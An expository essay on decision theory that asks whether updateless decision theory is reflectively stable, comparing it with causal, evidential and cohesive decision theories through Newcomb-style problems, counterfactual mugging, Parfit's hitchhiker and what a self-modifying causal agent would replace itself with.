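# Is updateless decision theory reflectively stable, and is it the only such decision theory?

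## What reflective stability is, and the theories it is asked of

A decision theory is a rule that selects an act based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. Philosophers usually ask which acts a given rule selects, but some agents could also choose their rule. A program that can edit its own source code could do this, and a person who signs a binding contract does something similar on a small scale. Such an agent has to use its current rule to decide which rule to follow next. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would keep it when given the chance to rewrite itself or build a successor.

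The test is attractive because it needs no outside standard of good choice. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, argue that if following a theory leads an agent to switch to a different one, the theory is in some sense inconsistent. Demski, in *Seeking Collaborators*, calls the requirement rather severe and values that severity because it rules out answers that would otherwise look good. We learn less from a pass than from a failure, because a rule that forbids all self-modification also passes, whatever else it gets wrong.

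An agent is reflectively consistent if it has no strict preference for replacing its way of deciding. It is reflectively stable, which is a stronger property, if it approves only successors that decide in the same way. A satisficer accepts any act whose expected utility clears some threshold and otherwise does nothing. A maximizer always takes the best act it can find. If a satisficer with a threshold of 50 could create either another satisficer, with an expected utility of 60, or a maximizer, with an expected utility of 90, it would approve either one because both clear the threshold. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because it has no strict preference for replacing satisficing, but it isn't reflectively stable because it would also approve the maximizer.

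A claim that an agent is stable must also specify which of its properties is stable. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily approve only successors that want the same, because any other successor would make fewer. Its goal is stable, but its decision theory may not be. Demski and colleagues use "tiling" for the persistence of a property across an agent's life when earlier stages of the agent do not want to change it in later ones. They say that one stage trusts another when it does not prefer to modify that other stage, and that a claim of trust only makes sense relative to a stated set of possible modifications.

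Philosophers have a related notion called dynamic consistency, which applies to plans, whereas reflective consistency applies to ways of deciding. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines it as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. That is, the plans an agent could rationally choose in advance, if she were sure of following them, should be the ones she could rationally carry out when the time comes. People who discount the future hyperbolically violate this condition. In an example from the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two. If both dates are a year further off, she clearly prefers the $200. As the year passes, her preference fades, though she has learned nothing new about the money.

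An agent who foresees such a change of mind will want to bind herself in advance, so dynamic inconsistency often leads to reflective inconsistency. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a predictor who rewards agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first act and punishes all others. An agent who carries out every plan she makes might still wish to adopt that rule before the predictor examines her.

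### Choosing by effects and choosing by evidence

Most arguments over decision theories rely on a few small problems, of which Newcomb's problem is the oldest. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were 99% correct put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has left, and the opaque box is already full or empty.

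Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, given what she now knows. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If she gives probability p to the million being there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p to her, and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both.

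Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given what you now know and treating the choice itself as evidence. Taking only the opaque box is very good evidence that the million is in it, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while that of taking both is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box and usually gets the million.

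Write u for utility, o for what the agent has observed, and E for the expectation by her prior, the probabilities she held before she observed anything. The two rules are then:

> CDT: act = argmax over a of E(u | do(a), o)
>
> EDT: act = argmax over a of E(u | a, o)

In these formulas, "argmax over a" means the a that makes the expression after it largest, and the bar means "conditional on". Both formulas condition on the observation and differ only in how they treat the act. The term do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the operation it stands for, which cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act to a, and traces the effects. An EDT agent instead conditions on the act as she would on any other news.

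Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives CDT in an older notation that makes the contrast easy to see:

> U(A) = the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on its actions. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter, "the million is there" and "the million is not there". The weight P(K) stays the same whichever act A the agent is evaluating. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A), so that the weights can vary with the act, turns the formula into EDT's. A probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so an agent certain that it will not take some act cannot use EDT to evaluate that act. Soares and Fallenstein count this technical problem against EDT.

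The prisoner's dilemma against a copy turns on the same disagreement and needs no predictor. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. The CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed at some probability p of cooperation, finds that defecting is worth $1,000 more at every p, and defects. Her twin does the same and they collect $1,000 each. The EDT agent takes her own cooperation as evidence of her twin's, and cooperates. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again, with the twin in the role of the predictor. (Soares and Fallenstein play it for smaller stakes: 2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 3 against 0 when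 the players differ.)

### When the agent has already seen the answer

CDT and EDT are both updateful, meaning that an agent who follows either theory evaluates acts by probabilities revised on everything she has observed so far. These two problems don't make that similarity obvious. In Newcomb's problem she can't see inside the box that matters before she chooses, but in the transparent version she can.

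Both boxes are now transparent, and the amounts are the same. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small box with its $1,000. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full. Taking both gives her $1,001,000, and taking only the large one gives her $1,000,000. EDT no longer recommends leaving the small box, because the agent can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. CDT and EDT agents therefore take both boxes. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so most such agents get only $1,000.

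In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that people who take one box fare better here, but still thinks the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares would judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well the agent does as a result.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept, because the agent knows that paying will bring her nothing. Omega, the stock predictor in this literature, is honest and never predicts wrongly. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules. Demski and colleagues use these stakes. The original version, in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), swaps heads and tails and uses larger sums. The agent is asked for $100 and can win $10,000, so a disposition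 to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

With the smaller sums, and by the probabilities the agent holds before the toss, the two dispositions come out as follows:

> Pay on heads: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
>
> Refuse on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Then the coin lands heads and she updates. Her probability of tails falls to zero, so the $100 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so an updateful agent refuses, whether she follows CDT or EDT.

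If she hears of the game early enough, she can foresee that she will refuse to pay, which by her present estimate will cost her $45. She would therefore give anything less than $45 for a way to bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she forfeits a larger sum if she turns Omega down. Here, any penalty above $10 would be enough to make her pay on heads. Without the contract she would refuse on heads, and so would get nothing on tails. Nesov then rules out this solution by stipulating that the agent first learns of the game after the coin has landed.

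The latest point at which an agent will commit to paying depends on its decision theory. In the LessWrong wiki's entry, Omega copies the agent at some moment, say by a detailed scan, and uses the copy to make its prediction. A CDT agent will commit before the scan, since doing so causes the copy to be a payer. After the scan, she will decline even if she hasn't yet learned how the coin fell, because she can no longer influence the copy, so committing has an expected cost of $5 and no benefit. An EDT agent would still accept at that point, because she takes her own choice as evidence about the copy's, and would decline only once she saw heads. The entry attaches two conditions to this account. The EDT agent must believe that her choice is correlated with the copy's, which EDT doesn't require but discussions of the problem usually assume. The agent must also give no weight to the possibility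 that she herself is the copy inside Omega's prediction; if she does, both CDT and EDT can lead her to pay.

Someone could accept every step of this and still deny that the updateful agent makes a mistake when she refuses. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, attributes a view of this kind to William MacAskill, who wrote that defecting can be the right act even where the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, acts and policies are judged by separate standards, so the two verdicts do not conflict. Demski objects that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, which a theory of isolated decisions leaves out. Whether the updateful agent is reflectively stable does not depend on who is right. If she foresees the mugging and can bind herself, her present beliefs and preferences would lead her to change how she decides later.

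### Updateless decision theory

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses what scores best by the probabilities she held before making any observations, and she keeps to that choice after observing.

Dai introduced the theory on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which tried to combine ideas from the forum's discussions into one proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a related theory, timeless decision theory, that he had not yet published. Dai pictures the agent as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. The world is a larger program, or a range of candidate programs, that runs S as a subroutine, possibly in several places. The agent works out how each candidate would run if S returned Y on input X, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility across all of them. In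 Dai's version of the mugging, the heads branch runs S on the input "heads", and the tails branch runs Omega's prediction of S on that same input. Both branches keep a weight of one half, even after the agent has seen heads.

This first version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. In the notation used above:

> UDT 1.0: act = argmax over a of E(u | my response to o is a)

In EDT's formula the agent takes the observation as known, while here it only identifies which response she is choosing. In the mugging she compares "my response to heads is to pay", worth $45, with "my response to heads is to refuse", worth nothing, and she pays even after seeing the coin land heads. In the transparent Newcomb problem she takes only the large box when she sees that it is full, since that response goes with $1,000,000 and taking both goes with $1,000. She also takes one box in the original problem and cooperates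 with her twin.

A UDT agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent must state the probability of red and is scored for accuracy. After any history of draws, her best answer is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what a Bayesian who updated at every draw would say. Her actions depend on what she sees, but the probabilities she uses to evaluate them stay fixed. According to Demski and colleagues, a UDT agent behaves as if she had updated whenever her response to one observation has a negligible effect on how likely the other possibilities are and on how well she does in them. This condition fails when Omega predicts her actions, because what she does on heads determines what she gets on tails.

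UDT 1.0 optimizes one response at a time and leaves the agent to guess at her other responses, a flaw that Dai himself reported in February 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. You ask an agent to press red or green, erase her memory of the choice, tell her that this is the second time, and ask again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be her prior probability that she presses green on the other occasion. Pressing green then has an expected value of $10 × q and pressing red $5 × (1 − q), so she presses red whenever q is below one third, and may do so both times. The problem depends on her being told which occasion it is. If the two occasions looked identical to her, she would be choosing a single response for both, and would press green.

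Dai's repair was to choose all the responses together. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and UDT 1.1 selects among policies:

> UDT 1.1: policy = argmax over π of E(u | my policy is π)

The button problem has four possible policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times and never has to guess what her other self will do. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) sets out both versions of the theory formally and shows that in the later one, UDT 1.1, the agent does all its calculation without reference to any input. When an input arrives, the agent only has to look up the entry for it in the winning policy.

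The idea of choosing by policy predates Dai's post. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier's 1994 work and mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. They count it as one of two ideas behind UDT. The other is that an agent should treat her choice as the output of an algorithm that any copy or accurate model of her shares. She then never considers impossible cases in which she defects and her exact twin cooperates. The formulas for UDT express this second idea by conditioning, as EDT does, rather than with do(a). An updateless theory could also use CDT's causal surgery, but according to the wiki's entry, Dai chose conditioning.

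An agent who follows CDT or EDT needs only her current beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. As Demski points out in *Coherent Care*, a UDT agent also needs a prior, and for real agents it is unclear what that prior should be, for instance which mathematical truths it should already include.

Researchers use "son-of-X", a term in the title of a 2016 essay by Scott Garrabrant, for whatever decision procedure an agent following theory X would choose to turn itself into. If X is reflectively stable, son-of-X decides as X does. Newcomb's problem is enough to show that son-of-CDT is not CDT. Demski still called UDT's reflective consistency only a conjecture in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), and the 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport offers proofs of it under stated assumptions.

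## Setting the terms of the test

Whether an agent would keep its decision theory depends on details that the bare question leaves open. Consider a CDT agent who cares only about money and who can add one exception to her rule, which is to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compares how she would judge this patch at two moments. Before the predictor examines her, adopting the patch will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. After the predictor has left, adopting it has no effect on the box. If the predictor is never wrong, the two options compare as follows:

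Before the prediction, keeping CDT is worth $1,000 and adopting the patch is worth $1,000,000. After the prediction, adopting the patch is worth $1,000 less than keeping CDT, whether or not the million is there.

She rewrites herself at the earlier moment but declines to at the later one, although her theory, her goals and the rules of the game are the same at both.

### What the test has to specify

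Besides the timing, a test of this kind has to specify which modifications the agent can make, whose probabilities are used to evaluate them, which decision problems she might face, and whether indifference counts as a pass.

Whether a theory passes depends on which modifications are available, because it only has to beat those. If the CDT agent's only alternative were a rule of taking neither box, she would keep CDT even before the prediction, since $1,000 is better than nothing. A theory fails if any available modification is better, even if the agent would finally choose a different one. Yudkowsky points out that the CDT agent might prefer some third rule to both CDT and the patched version. Showing that a theory passes is harder, because it has to be compared with every available modification. Yudkowsky knew of no formal framework for comparing decision rules in the abstract, so he argued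 from particular problems.

Her probabilities matter because the patch helps her only if she meets the predictor, in which case it gains her $999,000. If the patch costs $10, she will install it only if she thinks the chance of a meeting is above about 1 in 100,000. An onlooker who knew she would meet the predictor would recommend the patch even if she thought a meeting too unlikely to justify the cost.

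Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this dependence explicit. He calls a pair of probabilities and utilities a perspective, and a rule that picks an act for every possible decision problem a comprehensive strategy. A decision theory is self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategy its followers carry out is among those the theory ranks best from that perspective. He sets aside perspectives from which a theory could fail this test for reasons unrelated to the theory itself. For example, an agent may know that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet. She would do better with a fixed rule of betting on heads than with EDT, but only because she will have worse information when she applies EDT. Similarly, someone who values happiness now and expects to value only money later has a reason to restrict her later choices under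 any theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update on their evidence in the standard way, keep their present values, and follow the theory without lapses.

Agents with stable values can still pass the test trivially, by valuing their decision theory for its own sake. Yudkowsky describes a CDT agent so proud of her way of thinking that no sum of money would persuade her to give it up. She is reflectively consistent only because her utility function contains an enormous reward for using CDT. The test is therefore informative only for agents who value a decision theory for its results.

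Such agents will often be indifferent. Suppose our CDT agent is certain that she will never meet a predictor and that the patch is free. She then expects the same payoffs from the patched rule as from the original. Like the satisficer, she is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because she would also approve a successor that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who cares only about results is also indifferent between her own program and a differently written one that always makes the same choices. So if any such agent is to be stable, "deciding in the same way" has to mean making the same choices, and even then we should ignore ties, such as which of two identical banknotes to pick up.

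### Which decision problems count

Some environments would make almost any theory fail. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q. At 7 a.m. she checks whether the agent follows Q. She leaves the opaque box empty if the agent does and puts $1 million in it if not. Everyone then takes both boxes, since the agent's choice doesn't affect what they contain. Q-followers leave with $1,000 and everyone else leaves with $1,001,000. A Q-follower who learns of this at 6 a.m. will want to follow some other theory by 7.

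An environment could reward an agent for switching to any decision theory. If the test allowed every possible environment, only agents who refuse to modify themselves whatever the stakes would pass. Yudkowsky would think less of an agent who kept her algorithm when a superintelligence threatened to wipe out her species unless she changed it.

His remedy is a fairness assumption, under which payoffs may depend on what the agent does or would do, but not on how she reaches her decision. He calls a problem that satisfies it decision-determined. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the agent affects the payoff only through which boxes she takes, first through the prediction and then when she collects. It still qualifies if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, provided that rate is the same for everyone. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because the opaque box is left empty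 if the predictor expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

The condition applies to the mechanism that produces the payoffs, and past results can be a poor guide to that mechanism. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who has taken a certain vaccine was sick for a month. All of them happened to carry the same gene, and people with a different gene would be sick for only a day. The outcome therefore depends on genes as well as the choice of vaccine, although the record makes it look as if the choice alone determines it.

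A defender of CDT could ask for a test on a narrower class of problems. Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if its mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. No other agent can outperform a CDT agent on these problems, and CDT is reflectively consistent on them. Newcomb's problem falls outside the class because the predictor responds to an act the agent has not yet performed. CDT therefore passes a test limited to action-determined problems but fails one that covers all decision-determined problems.

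Yudkowsky's best argument for the wider class is a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds you stranded in the desert. Rescuing you will cost him $20 in food and fuel, and all you can offer is a promise to pay him $100 once you are home. He is selfish and a good judge of character, so he will take you only if he expects you to pay. If you would see no point in paying once safely home, he leaves you there. He cares only about the money, not about your theory of rationality or about rewarding irrational people. Ordinary people also try to predict each other and act on their predictions, so it seems arbitrary to exclude such cases.

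Yudkowsky adds that the argument against CDT applies even if the prediction has only a faint influence. He is right that a CDT agent's estimates would be slightly off, but a small error need not change what she does. At the stakes of Newcomb's problem, the patch makes her money only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because at that accuracy the better chance of finding the million is worth exactly the $1,000 she gives up. The proofs offered for UDT rely on formal versions of the fairness assumption.

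### A predictor built against one theory

Fairness rules out the predictor who hates Q-followers. It is less clear whether it rules out the anti-Newcomb problem, which someone can build against any theory by changing one detail of Newcomb's problem. The predictor no longer examines the player. She simulates what a follower of some fixed theory X would do in the player's place, and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. The payoffs are then:

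| What the simulated X-follower does | Player takes one box | Player takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Let X be UDT. A UDT agent playing this game sees that the simulation runs the same algorithm on the same inputs as she does. For her, this is the ordinary Newcomb problem, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the predictor simulated a UDT agent and not her.

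If the UDT agent can choose a successor before the game, the predictor will still simulate UDT, whichever successor she builds. She gains $1,000 by building one that takes both boxes, as long as her choice doesn't change which boxes the simulated agent takes. In that case, UDT in its usual form is reflectively inconsistent.

Whether this refutes UDT depends on how we read the fairness assumption. On one reading the problem is fair, because the simulated program is part of the environment, and once its output is settled, all players who make the same choice get the same amount. On another reading we ask what each player would get if she chose differently. A CDT agent who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. If a UDT agent took both, the simulated UDT agent would too, and the player would get $1,000. The same choice then has different payoffs for different algorithms, which fairness was supposed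 to rule out. The definition leaves open whether "what the agent would do" covers other runs of her program.

A theory could avoid the failure by taking both boxes whenever the predictor simulates the theory rather than the player. If the predictor simulates that theory, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the real agent gets $1,000. No successor could get more, so she has no reason to replace herself. She therefore passes the test for reflective consistency, but she gets less than the UDT agent, who fails her own version of the test and gets $1,000,000.

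In a cruder construction, the player picks one of several options, and the predictor fines anyone whose pick matches what theory X would pick. This clearly satisfies the fairness assumption, because the fine depends only on the option chosen. If X always picks the same option, its followers are always fined, and anyone who picks another option isn't. X can avoid this by choosing at random. With ten equally likely options, every player has a one in ten chance of a match, so no rival does better. This requires a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. Without one, a problem can satisfy the fairness assumption and still put the followers of a particular theory at a disadvantage.

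### What a failure shows

Suppose a theory does fail on problems that everyone accepts as fair. Critics of CDT conclude that the theory is wrong. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents who run CDT as their decision procedure can expect less utility over their lives than agents who run some other procedure.
2. An agent should run the procedure with the highest expected lifetime utility.
3. So an agent should not run CDT.
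4. If an agent should not run a procedure, then the matching claim about which acts are rational is false.
5. So CDT is false as a claim about which acts are rational.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. That step excludes self-effacing theories, meaning theories that are correct about what to do but imply that we shouldn't use them.

Yudkowsky supports the inference by distinguishing two ways of doing badly. In a medical version of the problem, most people with a certain gene chew gum, and the gene often causes fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. A CDT agent who has the gene will chew gum and will on average do worse than people who don't chew. She may wish for different genes, but she has no reason to wish for a different decision theory. In Newcomb's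 problem she does have such a reason, because she foresees her loss and anyone who took one box would avoid it, whatever their reasons.

Yudkowsky quotes a reply from James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in which Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel admits she would have been better off as the type of person who leaves the $1,000. But she says that when she wishes to be like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, with a million already in the box, and that this doesn't commit her to approving Irene's choice. Given the options Rachel had, taking the extra $1,000 was the best she could do.

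Yudkowsky answers that Rachel only needs to envy Irene's choice to take one box, and that Irene's genes and reasons are irrelevant. This distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the gum case, but it doesn't show that Rachel made a mistake when she faced the boxes. She can accept that her type determined what she was offered and still say that her type was no longer up to her. He and Rachel agree that she is reflectively inconsistent, but they disagree about whether that counts against her choice.

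### Blaming the lack of self-control

Another defence blames the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that some agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves to a future course of action. Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

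Their main example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half the apple, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which would make her worse off by 10. Eve treats each choice as independent of the others. Whatever she does about the rest, taking this piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes every piece and ends up at −9. If she had followed a rule of taking only the first 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Acting like a CDT agent is therefore a poor strategy by CDT's own standard. EDT falls short of its own standard in the transparent Newcomb problem.

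If Eve can bind herself at the start, she will commit to a finite number of pieces. Likewise, an EDT agent who can bind herself before she sees into the boxes will commit to taking only the large one. Meacham concludes that for agents with this ability both theories recommend themselves, because he asks whether the agent's whole course of action, including the binding, is the best available by her theory. Yudkowsky would count the same behaviour as a failure when the agent binds herself by installing a new rule, because reflective stability requires that she still decide by her original theory afterwards.

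Committing to a choice in advance doesn't always make a CDT agent rich. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. No commitment she makes can cause the $1 million to be there, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She also doesn't want to commit to taking only one box, so by her own standard she has nothing to correct.

Meacham ends by rejecting the Binding Principle. He argues that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that doing well there doesn't excuse her theory for doing badly in the original one. He compares the principle to an older defence of CDT that relied on coin tosses. Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. If the man can decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he has an even chance of survival,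 but this doesn't show what a man without such a coin should do. Meacham accepts that a theory is blameless if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but he then offers a theory that avoids it.

His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to perform the act she would have wanted to bind herself to. It scores each comprehensive strategy S by her initial probabilities and utilities:

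> Value of S = the sum over w of P₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and u₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities. The colon can stand for a causal or an evidential connection, so the theory comes in both versions. This is the procedure of Meacham's that resembles UDT.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities rather than her current ones. He replies that asking this is circular if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by current probabilities. The reply is fair, but it leaves open which initial probabilities to use. He mentions the agent's first actual probabilities, which seem an arbitrary choice, but prefers the ones she ought to have with no evidence.

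His own theory also gives an awkward result for an alcoholic who would most enjoy going to a bar and staying sober, but who expects to drink if she goes. The theory evaluates strategies on the assumption that she follows them, so it recommends going to the bar.

### A true theory that no one should use

Defenders of CDT can also accept the first three steps of the critics' argument and reject the fourth. "CDT" may refer to a criterion, which says what makes an act rational, or to a procedure that an agent uses to make decisions. Utilitarians have long drawn this distinction. A utilitarian may believe both that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and that people who calculate happiness all day produce less of it. She can recommend simple rules of honesty and kindness without giving up her view of what makes acts right. Similarly, a philosopher can hold that taking both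 boxes is rational and still advise people to become one-boxers before the predictor arrives.

The utilitarian, though, recommends rules of thumb because people calculate badly or because others dislike calculators, so a perfect calculator whom nobody could see through might not need them. The CDT agent, by contrast, has to change even if she calculates perfectly, and her new rule has to govern the same decision on which it disagrees with CDT. Her replacement, son-of-CDT, also treats otherwise similar predictions differently depending on when they were made, which critics count as a further defect. None of this makes the criterion contradict itself, but the criterion alone doesn't determine what kind of agent to build.

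A more general objection is that, with suitable rewards, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. Yudkowsky gives a version of it on behalf of CDT's defenders. Suppose a superintelligence pays a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. You might do well to make yourself believe it, but the sky would still be blue. By the same reasoning, an agent's willingness to give up CDT for money doesn't show that CDT is false.

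The usual answer is to count only modifications that improve results on fair problems, preferably a wide range of them. This excludes the most arbitrary bribes, such as a reward for believing in a green sky, which depends on the agent's state of mind. It allows Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. The objection isn't fully answered, though, because someone who thinks that only action-determined problems are fair will regard the million in Newcomb's problem as another bribe.

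### "Don't make things worse"

Many philosophers who keep CDT as a criterion do so because they think it is irrational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse, and they find this principle more compelling than any demand for self-endorsement. The two conflict in the case of the stranded traveller. In the desert, her best policy is to be someone who pays, since otherwise she will be left there. The policy works only if she would still pay once she is home and safe. But paying the $100 then would definitely make her worse off, so the principle forbids it.

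The conflict is starker in a case involving a bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ has put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if the prediction was that the agent would take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. The agent looks and sees the bomb. If her policy is to take the right-hand box when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and lose $100. If her policy is to take the left-hand box, she dies only if the predictor has made a mistake. By her prior, the second policy is better unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. A UDT agent who values her life at less than that takes the left-hand box and is blown up.

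Defenders of UDT reply that she lost a bet at extremely favourable odds, and that any lost bet looks foolish in hindsight. They add that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself before the prediction would choose to become someone who violates the principle, because always obeying it makes things worse. Defenders of the principle accept this but deny that it matters, because they never claimed that obeying the principle was the best policy to install.

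No criterion can satisfy both the principle and the ban on self-effacing theories if cases like these count as fair. One response is to keep whichever requirement seems more compelling and drop the other. Another is to doubt that there is a single correct criterion of rational action, much as Arrow's theorem led people to doubt that any voting system could have every property they wanted. Both sides agree about what the traveller would do if she could rewrite herself in the desert, but they disagree about whether that affects what she should do once she is home.

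## What causal decision theory would replace itself with

A CDT agent who gains the power to rewrite herself need not settle for a patch that covers only Newcomb's problem. Suppose she gains it at 7 a.m. She can then specify how she will respond to everything she might ever observe. If she can work out the effects of every such specification, she can compare CDT with all its rivals at once. She lists the complete policies open to her, computes the expected utility that installing each one would cause, and installs the best:

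> successor = argmax over π of E₇(u | do(my policy from 7 a.m. on is π))

E₇ is her expectation given everything she knows at 7 a.m. P is the winning policy, and P-bot is the program that carries it out.

No real agent could finish the list, but she would make the same choices by following a shorter rule, which is to act at each later moment on the policy that looked best at 7 a.m. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that a CDT agent who can modify herself at time t will choose to optimize forever after according to the causal effects as they stood at t.

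P-bot differs from CDT in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see whether the large box contains $1,000,000 before she chooses. Suppose the predictor scans her the day after the switch. At 7 a.m. she compares two policies for what to do if she sees that the large box is full. Installing a policy of taking both boxes would cause the predictor to leave the large box empty, and she would get $1,000. Installing a policy of taking only the large box would cause the predictor to fill it, and she would get $1,000,000, so she installs that policy. The next day P-bot sees the million and takes only the large box, whereas an unmodified CDT agent would have found that box empty.

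She has to install the policy because intending to follow it would not be enough. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on the online reference site Arbital, gives an example. A CDT agent expecting a visit from Omega pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000. Once Omega has made its prediction, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if she believed Omega had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

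Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he describes the commitment as turning the agent's future self into an automaton that executes a plan instead of deciding from its own information and goals. That description fits P-bot well if P-bot is a long table of responses, but less well if P-bot has to calculate what the 7 a.m. policy prescribes, since that can take as much thought as any other decision. The CDT agent has the same reason to install P-bot in either case.

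### Two games with scans on either side of the switch

P-bot looks much like a UDT agent, who also chooses a whole policy and keeps to it, but the two differ in the following pair of ordinary Newcomb games. An infallible predictor scans the agent at 6 a.m. for game A and at 8 a.m. for game B. The agent can rewrite herself at 7 a.m., and she plays both games at 9 a.m. The predictor takes the 7 a.m. opportunity into account in both predictions.

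Let p be the probability she gives at 7 a.m. to the million being in game A's opaque box. Her four policies compare as follows:

| Game A | Game B | Value by her causal estimate at 7 a.m. | What a player with this policy collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000,000 × p + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both boxes | Opaque box only | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box only | Both boxes | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
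| Opaque box only | Opaque box only | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

An unmodified CDT agent takes both boxes in both games and collects $2,000. At 7 a.m. she expects to do much better by installing a policy of one-boxing in game B, because this will cause the 8 a.m. predictor to predict one-boxing. Nothing she installs can causally affect the 6 a.m. prediction, so she treats p as fixed and expects one-boxing in game A to lose her $1,000. Her successor therefore takes both boxes in game A, only the opaque box in game B, and collects $1,001,000.

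A UDT agent whose prior dates from before both scans compares the policies by conditioning on each, which gives the figures in the last column. She therefore takes only the opaque box in both games and collects $2,000,000. The CDT agent can see that UDT agents end up with more money, but if someone offered her UDT's program at 7 a.m., she would still prefer P-bot and would pay up to $1,000 to have it instead.

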